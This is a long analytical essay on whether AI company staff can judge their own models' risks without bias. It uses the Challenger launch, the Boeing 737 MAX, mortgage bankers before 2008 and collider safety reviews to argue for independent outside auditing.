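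Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. His point about the reasons is fair, but the timing is weaker evidence, since a company that had finished one investigation into three people would probably tell them all at once. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the disappearing messages may have contained some that could have cleared the three or confirmed the accusation.

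Korbak says colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong have to guess which conversations are safe, and the cautious choice is to avoid any they are unsure about.

Fear would also make dissent harder to measure. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees have serious concerns. If half of them speak up, their managers hear from 15 people. If fear reduces that to one in ten, managers hear from three, an 80% drop, even though just as many employees are concerned. So even if open argument at OpenAI is evidence against bias, later quiet may not mean that employees agree.

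Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They asked for answers by 13 November.

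Three days after that deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess parts of its safety work from inside the company. The terms limit informal contact with staff. Assessors from one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this rule and OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An employee whose manager dislikes her raising a concern may well not want OpenAI told about it first. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, except for categories such as the design of its models.

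### Warnings that did not change the decision

Dissent can also make no difference even when it is accurate and comes from the right people. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because cold weather might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know the engineers had objected.

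Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. With the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was close to what happened, and the managers' was far too low. These calculations assume the same risk on every flight, although NASA changed the design after *Challenger*.

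Feynman did not know whether the managers believed their figure. He suggested that they might have used it to reassure the government and keep the funding coming, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. An outsider who had interviewed only the engineers would have found little sign of bias at NASA, but would have misjudged the launch because the engineers, who had the better estimate, did not have the final say.

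Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The *New York Times* saw the messages, and DT Next published its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures, while a spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously.

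These warnings had a better chance of being heeded than the engineers' did because they reached top executives in writing. The executives reportedly did not dispute the danger but gave the schedule priority, which looks more like a decision to accept the risk than motivated reasoning about it. More accurate staff assessments would not have helped if the executives were going to put the release date first.

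Such cases look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Journalists look for the warning that came true, but a company with thousands of engineers will receive many that do not. If executives had acted on every security email, they might never have released anything. We can't say that they ignored good warnings more than bad ones without knowing how often staff warned about something that turned out to be harmless.

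Internal objections sometimes change company decisions. In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Wiblin argues that staff pressure has achieved an impressive amount with modest effort, partly because AI companies fear losing the people they need. Coxon agrees that companies fear losing staff but is more cynical about the effects. He said at Stanford that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees".

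Shelving a model is a substantive response, but the researchers' objection was not OpenAI's only reason to hold back. By then the company had suffered a notorious security failure and was under heavy public pressure. The two employees who wrote months earlier had no such accident to point to.

A company could find out how well it listens by recording every serious internal warning, with its date, the reply and what happened afterwards. It could then check whether managers acted more often on the warnings that proved right than on those that proved wrong. The record would also protect managers, who could show how many false alarms they had dealt with. Someone outside the chain of command would have to keep the record, and log each warning before anyone knew whether it was right.

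## When a mistake could kill the judge too

Nobody who argued over the *Challenger* launch was on board the shuttle, and when an auditor approves false accounts, investors bear most of the loss. An AI company employee can lose no more on her shares than they are worth, but if she misjudges a risk of human extinction, she and her family could die. She therefore seems to have a better reason than any auditor to get the answer right.

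The risk that a mistake could kill the judge too can reduce her bias only if she believes the danger is real, fear makes her judgment more accurate, and her accuracy makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Afraid of AI, but not of this model

Many AI company staff seem to believe in the danger, judging by their letters and resignations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares AI risk with the *Challenger* decision, describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with experts' rough estimates.

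A safety assessment, however, concerns one model. A researcher may think there is a 20% chance that AI eventually kills everyone, but only a one-in-a-million chance that the model she is assessing does. Her fear of death gives her little reason to take extra care with that assessment, even though she sincerely believes her industry is dangerous.

Fear also has much less effect on employees who are already complacent, though it may keep worried ones from becoming so. A researcher who has persuaded herself that a model is harmless isn't afraid of it, so the threat to her life doesn't make her check again.

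### What accuracy is worth to one employee

Believing that the danger is small has its comforts. An employee who believes it can sleep better, avoid arguments with colleagues and keep a well-paid job without guilt. Let b be what these comforts are worth to her, d her decisiveness, and L the loss she would suffer in a catastrophe. Suppose for now that the comfortable belief is false, and that the company's decision alone determines whether she lives. The belief is still worth holding, for her privately, if

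b > d × L.

Hardly anyone does this sum consciously. It shows whether she has a selfish reason to resist a belief that she would enjoy holding.

Economists usually estimate the money value of L from the extra pay people accept for a small risk of death. If lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, then 1,000 lumberjacks together receive $1 million for each death, so the value of one life is $1 million. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) is a blog post that quotes this example from the *New York Times* and calls it invented. The post agrees with the economist Peter Dorman, who disputes that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. Any figure for L is therefore rough. The table's $10 million is an assumption, as are its other figures.

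| Employee | Value of the comfortable belief (b) | Decisiveness (d) | Expected personal loss (d × L) | Is the belief worth holding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has little influence | $20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Leads the safety assessment | $20,000 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | No |
| Chief executive | $5 million | 1 in 4 | $2.5 million | Yes |

On these figures, the threat of death should most affect the judgment of the person who leads the assessment, because she has real influence but no fortune to protect. The chief executive has far more influence, but she would also lose far more money, status and pride if she reached an alarming conclusion. The result for her depends heavily on the value she places on her life. Rich people may pay more to avoid a risk of death, and if she valued her life at more than $20 million, the reassuring belief would no longer be worth holding.

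The table also exaggerates the personal cost of being wrong, because a release that looks too risky will often do no harm. Let p be the chance that stopping the release would save the employee's life. The condition then becomes

b > d × p × L.

If p is 10%, the expected losses fall to $100, $10,000 and $250,000, and all three people gain from the comfortable belief. Anyone who accepts the "better us than others" argument should set p even lower, because she expects a rival to build the same thing whatever her company does.

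Concern for other people changes the result much more than concern for oneself. Suppose the employee with little influence would pay one dollar per life to save the world's eight billion people. Her L is then $8 billion, and even with p at 10% her expected loss is $80,000, four times what the comfortable belief is worth to her. So the best reason to expect her to be careful is the danger to everyone else rather than to herself. But few people feel that a danger to billions is billions of times worse than a danger to one. An auditor who cared about investors' savings would have a similar but smaller reason to be careful.

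A belief can also be worth holding for each employee individually but disastrous if they all hold it. If 5,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, and their influence simply adds up, together they have a one-in-two chance of deciding it. If the danger is real and they all ignore it, each gains comfort worth $20,000 and loses an expected $5 million. They would be much better off if they all acknowledged the danger, but none of them gains by being the only one who does.

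### Why people come to believe that dangerous work is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens described a similar problem in 1982. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) summarises their theory, in which people choose a line of work with accurate beliefs about its hazards. Once in the job, they play down those hazards to spare themselves fear, as they foresaw they would, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. Joe Carlsmith took a precaution against this kind of shift by publishing his views before he joined Anthropic, so that others could see whether they changed.

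Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding that workers in more dangerous industries thought their jobs were more dangerous. This is some evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which workers notice no danger at all. But the same pattern would appear if every worker believed the risk was half its true size. Workers in a dangerous factory also hear about accidents, whereas AI staff have never seen the catastrophe they are trying to judge.

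Brunnermeier and Parker developed a more general theory, in which people's beliefs balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the bad decisions it causes. A little optimism usually makes people clearly happier and does almost no harm, because a slightly wrong belief leads to a slightly wrong decision. The harm grows faster than the pleasure as the belief moves further from the truth.

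Suppose that understating a danger by x percentage points gives someone peace of mind worth $1,000x but costs her $100x² in bad decisions. Her net gain is

1,000x − 100x²,

which is largest when x = 5. If bad decisions become ten times as costly, the best x falls to 0.5. This supports the view that high stakes reduce bias, and Brunnermeier and Parker note that people tend to be more accurate when they have more to lose from a biased belief.

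But a threat to her life also makes peace of mind more valuable. If its value also rises tenfold, the best x returns to 5. Low decisiveness then favours optimism, because an employee gets all of the peace of mind but has only a small chance of making the decision that matters. Higher stakes could therefore make the person who controls a decision more accurate and everyone else less accurate.

### When denial spreads through a group

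Brunnermeier and Parker's theory considers one person at a time. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asked what happens when people's fates depend on each other's beliefs. In his theory, a group works on a joint project and everyone receives the same news about it. If the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or deny it and carry on. Members enjoy looking forward to success, which gives them a reason to deny bad news.

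Whether one member's denial spreads to the others depends on whether it hurts them. On a losing football team, a player who refuses to believe that the match is lost keeps running, which helps her teammates and makes the score easier for them to accept. In a bank with a reckless strategy, colleagues who ignore the warning signs make the eventual losses worse. The truth then becomes more frightening, and each employee has more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

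A group can get stuck in either realism or denial if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL),

where

- θH is the value of carrying on if the project is good;
- θL is the value of carrying on if it is bad, which must be negative here;
- q is the probability, before any news arrives, that the project is good;
- α is the share of each member's result that depends on her own actions, so that 1 − α depends on everyone else's.

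The left side is the ordinary temptation to think the project is good, which exists even if nobody else's mistakes matter. The right side is the harm a member suffers when the others carry on with a bad project. If the harm is greater than the temptation, there is a range of cases in which a member's best response is to match their colleagues, whether those colleagues are realistic or in denial. Whether a group falls within that range depends on how much its members value hope.

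For example, let q be 0.8, θH be 10 and θL be −20. The left side is 0.2 × 30 = 6. If nine-tenths of each person's result depends on the others, the right side is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the condition holds. If only one-tenth does, the right side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the condition fails. The project is equally dangerous in both cases, but people can get stuck in denial together only when enough of each person's result depends on the others.

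AI companies fit the theory well in some respects. Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures that combine a new and complex technology, potential profit and a small chance of disaster, and in groups whose members have few ways out. AI researchers can easily find other jobs, which would normally protect them. But leaving doesn't protect anyone from extinction. Jacob Coxon gave up his job and his Anthropic shares, but he is as exposed to Anthropic's mistakes as before. For this danger, the group with no way out includes the staff of every rival company.

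A worse disaster can push the group towards realism or denial. A member's own wrong decision would hurt her more, which favours realism. But if her colleagues are already in denial, the harm they could do her is also more frightening, which favours denial. Bénabou finds that terrible news can shock a group out of its delusion when its members' fates are only loosely connected, but can drive a previously realistic group into denial when their fates are closely connected. If one mistake could kill everyone in the group, their fates are about as closely connected as they can be.

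In Bénabou's theory, subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' attitude to bad news, because a chief executive's delusion can ruin her employees while one employee's delusion hardly affects her. This makes it more worrying that the chief executive in the table gained from a comfortable belief.

The theory also explains why a company might protect critics in advance and resent them later. Before any news arrives, its members benefit from a rule that lets critics repeat bad news, because it makes denial harder to keep up. Once members are in denial, they may all want to silence the critics.

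None of this shows that AI staff are in denial. Realism can be as stable as denial, and a company whose employees regularly discuss extinction over lunch may have settled into realism. Bénabou relied on case studies and official inquiries, and wrote that nobody had formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm. He also assumed that everyone receives the same news, but in an AI company only a few people may see a worrying test result.

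### Do high stakes make people more accurate?

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large payments would remove common errors of reasoning. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems with known answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 Kenyan shillings in total, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them.

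Students who could win the large bonus spent 39% longer on the problems, but did little better:

| Problem | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 10 points higher | Unlikely |
| Estimating the chance of an illness or accident, in percentages | 11% | 3 points lower | Yes |
| The same, with counts of people and a diagram | 25% | 7 or 8 points higher | Yes |
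| Testing an abstract rule about cards | 19% | 5 points lower | Yes |
| Testing a familiar rule about drinking age | 59% | 3 points higher | Yes |

The large bonus did not noticeably reduce the influence of an arbitrary number on students' estimates either. Researchers and economics students surveyed by Enke and colleagues had predicted that the bonus would raise performance by about 25%.

High stakes seem to help when people only need to stop and think, but not when they don't know how to approach the problem. An AI evaluator who fears for her life may spend another week on a test and still misread the results. The experiment shows that people still make ordinary mistakes when the stakes are high, but it leaves open whether they still engage in wishful thinking, because the students had no reason to want a wrong answer.

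Bénabou describes several experiments that come closer to that question. In one, researchers assigned people to be buyers or sellers and paid them for accurate predictions of a future price. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. In others, people who received information about how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness responded less to bad news than to good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank.

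Medical tests may offer the best comparison for a judge whose own life is at risk. Bénabou cites evidence that many people avoid check-ups, or refuse tests for HIV or for genes linked to certain cancers, even when the results are anonymous. A patient usually has far more control over her treatment than an AI employee has over her company. If fear of death can stop the patient from looking at the evidence, we should not assume it will make the employee look harder. Many patients do take the tests, though, so fear affects people differently.

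### The bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages together and sold them to investors as securities. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested the common assumption that the bankers knew house prices would crash and sold the securities anyway, by looking at what the bankers had done with their own money.

"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" compared the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business with those of 400 analysts who covered shares outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The managers came from the registration list of a 2006 industry conference. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold houses or at least bought fewer between 2004 and 2006.

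The managers instead bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones, and their housing investments performed significantly worse overall than those of the other groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Over the next three years they sold many of these homes, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

This is a hard case for anyone who thinks personal exposure produces good judgment. A manager had almost complete control over whether she bought a second house, so her d was close to 1, and she stood to lose a lot of her own money. She was also closer to the mortgage market than a lawyer was, but that did not prevent the mistake. One explanation is that she carried a belief that helped her at work into her personal decisions.

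The managers may also have made an honest mistake. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who used all the available information rationally might not have spotted the bubble. The researchers could not see whether managers had protected themselves by betting against housing in other ways, though such bets were difficult to make. The purchases are also weak evidence of what managers thought of the riskiest mortgages, since the managers did not borrow on those terms.

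In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the securities managers. These lawyers knew the housing market but did not work in selling mortgages to investors. The published study replaced them with lawyers from other fields, so this is only preliminary evidence that informed outsiders judged better.

Bénabou cites another study of the same crisis that may apply more closely to AI. Analysts at the banks understood fairly well how their securities would perform if house prices fell, but they thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to fall. Similarly, an AI researcher may be able to describe in detail how a model could cause a disaster and still underestimate how likely that is.

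Researchers could try to study the private decisions of AI staff, as Cheng and colleagues did with the bankers. This would be difficult, because a person can buy little that protects her from extinction. And an employee who stops paying into her pension may expect to die before she needs it, or may expect AI to make everyone rich.

### Physicists who judged whether they might destroy the Earth

The closest precedent is a group of physicists who assessed whether their own experiments could end the world. In the late 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider to smash atomic nuclei together. Some people worried that its collisions might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet.

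*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", which only led journalists to ask more questions. A panel then reported that theory "firmly excluded" the possibility and that empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet. Around the same time, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that later built the Large Hadron Collider, also studied the question.

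These physicists would have died too if they were wrong, but they also belonged to a profession that wanted the experiments to go ahead. Their conclusion was probably right, since both colliders ran for years without harm. But this safe record is weak evidence of how well they judged the evidence they had. The Earth would very likely have survived even if the risk had been one in 1,000, and if it had been destroyed, nobody would have been left to record it.

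Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised the limits that physicists had put on the risk by using astrophysical data. A small probability can still mean many expected deaths when everyone is at risk. With eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year amounts to

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

expected deaths a year. Kent compared the collider limits with the rules for radiation hazards. Even on assumptions that were very tolerant of risk and gave no value to future generations, he calculated that the chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. That is roughly one expected death every 125,000 years.

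*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* suggests how able physicists could fall short of such a standard. In everyday research, they can sensibly ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being true, but when they are trying to rule out the end of the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high. The paper recommends that someone play devil's advocate by looking for flaws in the case for safety, though it does not claim that the risk was large. The physicists had apparently kept their usual habits even though a mistake could have killed them too, perhaps because they never took the threat seriously enough to be afraid.

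A very low estimate has a further weakness. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability *if her argument is correct*. The theory, the way she modelled the problem or the arithmetic may be wrong. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

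Suppose that an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The second term alone is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is 100 times the original estimate. These figures are assumed, but even a very careful expert would struggle to show that her argument had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, once spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is mistaken.

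The same is true when AI companies call a risk "very low". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in the February 2026 risk report but found the argument for it inadequate. A reader who had only that argument should have raised their estimate of the risk to allow for the chance that the argument was wrong. This correction matters much less for an employee who already puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, because a flaw in her reasoning could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

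Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment itself. Everybody has a stake in the survival of the Earth, but that did not reassure him about physicists who wanted the collider to run.

### People who may die waiting

AI staff expect much larger benefits from their work than the collider physicists did. Nobody's life depended on finding out what happens when gold nuclei collide, but some people at AI companies expect their models to cure major diseases, so they believe that delay kills people too.

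About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, and that postponing a model by three months postpones this benefit by three months. The delay then costs

60 million × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1.5 million lives.

That is a terrible loss, but it is about one in 5,300 of the people alive today. Someone who counted every living person equally should accept the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than that. Someone who also counted future generations should accept it for a much smaller reduction. These assumptions favor the case for speed, because one model's release rarely determines when a cure arrives.

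Personal stakes can produce a different answer. A 35-year-old researcher has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying within a year, while her 80-year-old father has about a 1 in 20 chance. On the same assumptions, the delay raises her risk of death by 1 in 40,000 and his by 1 in 800. For her own sake, she should want the delay even if it makes extinction only slightly less likely, but the reduction has to be 50 times as large to justify the delay for his. Both would die in a catastrophe, so the threat of death doesn't make everyone who faces it favor caution.

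Hoping for large benefits can also distort her estimate of the danger itself. The number of people a model could help has no bearing on whether its safeguards work, but the more good she expects from the model, the more she will want them to work. In Bénabou's theory, denial is easier to sustain and realism is harder when success is more attractive. Brunnermeier and Parker similarly expect people to overestimate the returns on their investments and to like gambles with a small chance of an enormous prize.

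A company could test whether hope affects evaluators' judgment of danger by giving two groups the same file on a model's safeguards and telling only one group that hospitals are waiting to use the model. If that group rated the safeguards as stronger, hope would have affected its judgment, because both groups had the same evidence.

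## Duties, liability and outside checks

A hopeful evaluator does harm only if nobody corrects her before the company acts on her judgment or publishes it. Suppose that in every 100 assessments, an AI company's staff wrongly clear 10 dangerous models. A reviewer who checks every assessment and catches 60% of these mistakes leaves 4. An equally good reviewer who sees only a fifth of the assessments catches

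10 × 1/5 × 60% = 1.2,

and leaves about 9. The figures are invented, but they show why a published assessment can be less biased than the people who wrote it, and why that depends on how much the reviewer gets to see.

Review can also change how the evaluator thinks. In a 1999 survey of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgment makes people more careful mainly when they know in advance that they'll have to do it and don't know what their audience wants to hear. When they know the audience's view, they tend to move towards it. An AI researcher whose manager has a launch date to meet knows what the manager wants to hear, so she might judge better if she also had to answer to an outside reviewer whose views she didn't know.

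### What the law expects of each profession

Professions rely on duties and penalties as well as reviewers. The table gives the position in the United States, in outline.

| | Auditor | Doctor | Financial adviser | AI company employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | To the client company, and under securities law to its investors | To the patient | To the client, with a stricter standard for some advisers than others | To the employer, like any other employee |
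| Licence to lose | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a registration | None |
| Personal liability | Fines and bans; her firm usually pays any damages | Malpractice claims, which insurance usually covers | Fines, bans and clients' claims, which her firm often pays | Rare; AI safety laws mainly penalise the company |
| Independence from what she judges | Required; she may not own the client's shares | Not required, but drug companies must report what they pay her | Not required; many sell their own firm's products | Not required; she may have built the model and own shares in the company |
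| When errors come to light | Often years later, when the client corrects its accounts or collapses | Within days or years, or never | After years, because luck can hide bad advice | Within minutes for a jailbreak, perhaps never for a small risk of catastrophe |

Besides deterring dishonest professionals, a licence helps honest ones resist pressure. An auditor can tell her client that signing would end her career, and the client knows that any replacement would face the same risk. An AI researcher has no licence to lose, so she can't make that argument, and her manager can give the work to someone less strict without breaking any rule. But licensing would be hard to introduce now because AI researchers still disagree about which tests are good enough. A medical board can punish a doctor because doctors broadly agree on what competent treatment looks like.

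Personal liability could even make judgment worse. An auditor who finds an error in accounts she approved last year exposes herself to a claim, so she has a reason not to look for errors. If AI evaluators could lose their houses over a wrong assessment, some would warn about everything and others would avoid putting their doubts in writing. It is safer to hold the company liable, because it controls the schedule and can afford to pay.

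Even auditors, who face the strictest rules in the table, tended to favour the client in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. But the cases were invented, so no investor could have sued, and the experiment doesn't show how liability would have affected their judgments.

### Nobody expects independence

The comparison between auditors and AI staff has a more basic flaw. The law requires a listed company to hire an outside auditor, whose opinion is worth paying for only because she is supposed to be independent. An employee who assesses her own company's model is more like the accountants in the finance department who prepare the accounts, and nobody calls their work an audit. Readers of a system card should expect bias in the company's favor, even though the same bias would be a scandal in an auditor.

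If they did expect the bias, they could discount the company's claims and it would do less damage, but people don't seem to be good at this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict, the advisers exaggerated more, and the people relying on them did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Their estimates were less accurate than those of people who had not been told about the conflict. Estimating the value of coins is very different from judging the risk of biological weapons, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

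Even a reader who knew the average bias would often apply the wrong correction to a particular company. Suppose two companies each report a 1% risk. One is accurate and the other reports a fifth of the true figure, so the real risks are 1% and 5%. If the reader can't tell which is which, she might triple both figures to 3%, which is right on average but off by two percentage points for each company. The accurate company would also gain nothing from its honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the market for AI, where responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones can make much the same claims at lower cost.

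Discounting a company's claims also protects people less in AI than in finance. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can refuse to buy its shares. Someone who distrusts a safety assessment can refuse to use the model, but that won't protect her if the model helps somebody else start an epidemic. The company decides based on its own estimate, however sceptical its readers are.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

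Boeing employees judged their own company's product under much stricter rules than AI companies have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an aircraft design is safe, but it has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers, though they still had to represent the FAA's interests when approving designs.

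About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system during the development of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79.

Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but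 Boeing did not tell the FAA.

The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, conducted two years before the first crash. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators found signs of such pressure on the MAX project itself.

These figures don't measure bias, because an engineer can feel pressure and resist it, or may stop feeling it after coming to share her manager's view. Withholding a test result also looks more like knowing silence than motivated reasoning. In December 2020, Congress tried to reduce the pressure by requiring the FAA to approve each person Boeing chose and by setting penalties for managers who interfered with their work. In 2021 the FAA questioned 32 of these employees, and about 35% still raised concerns about pressure or independence. That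 sample is too small to show whether conditions had improved since 2016. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms had reduced opportunities for retaliation but left some, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

Inquiries differed on whether delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was effective and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. It had a point about the long run, since U.S. airlines flew from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, in aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify. The MAX was the system's worst failure, so judging the system by that case alone is misleading.

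Like Boeing, AI companies rely on employees who know the product better than any outsider and whose managers have a schedule to keep. Most differences make the AI case look worse. Boeing's engineers had written safety standards to apply and a legal duty to the regulator, which could take away their authority. The crashes also left wreckage and flight recorders, which helped investigators find the cause within months. An AI evaluator has no such duty or regulator, and her mistakes may leave no comparable evidence. However, AI companies publish more about their tests than Boeing did about MCAS, and their staff argue more openly.

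The penalties at Boeing fell mostly on the company, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The only employee to stand trial was a pilot accused of deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him. AI companies could at least copy Boeing's survey and ask evaluators anonymously whether they feel undue pressure and whether they would dare to report it. This would cost almost nothing.

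### What an independent audit would need

The obvious remedy is to hire outside auditors, as the law requires companies to do for their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with secure access to confidential information check a leading developer's safety claims and judge its practices against suitable standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company.

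Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

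To keep auditors independent, they propose several rules:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement should stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People must wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or back again.
- Auditors should depend less on fees from the companies they audit.

The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. This is the kind of conflict of interest the paper describes, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

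The paper also notes that many experts hold equity in AI companies. This makes independence difficult, because the people who understand these models best have often worked for the companies that make them. A waiting period does not help much if a former employee keeps her shares, as Jacob Coxon did with his in OpenAI. Owning shares in one company could also bias an auditor against its main rival. Excluding all shareholders would remove this bias but might leave auditors who know too little to challenge the staff. It would be better to exclude experts only from audits of companies in which they hold shares, or of those companies' direct competitors, and to pay the best experts enough to make selling their shares worthwhile.

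### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

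Ten days later Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement with METR, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on the spring arrangement, under which Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its risk report.

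Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires this of new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. That is understandable, but readers who see only approved reports can't know what any withheld reports contain.

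METR takes no payment for this work, which avoids the most obvious problem with auditors. It instead raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies, and it could do little of this work without that access.

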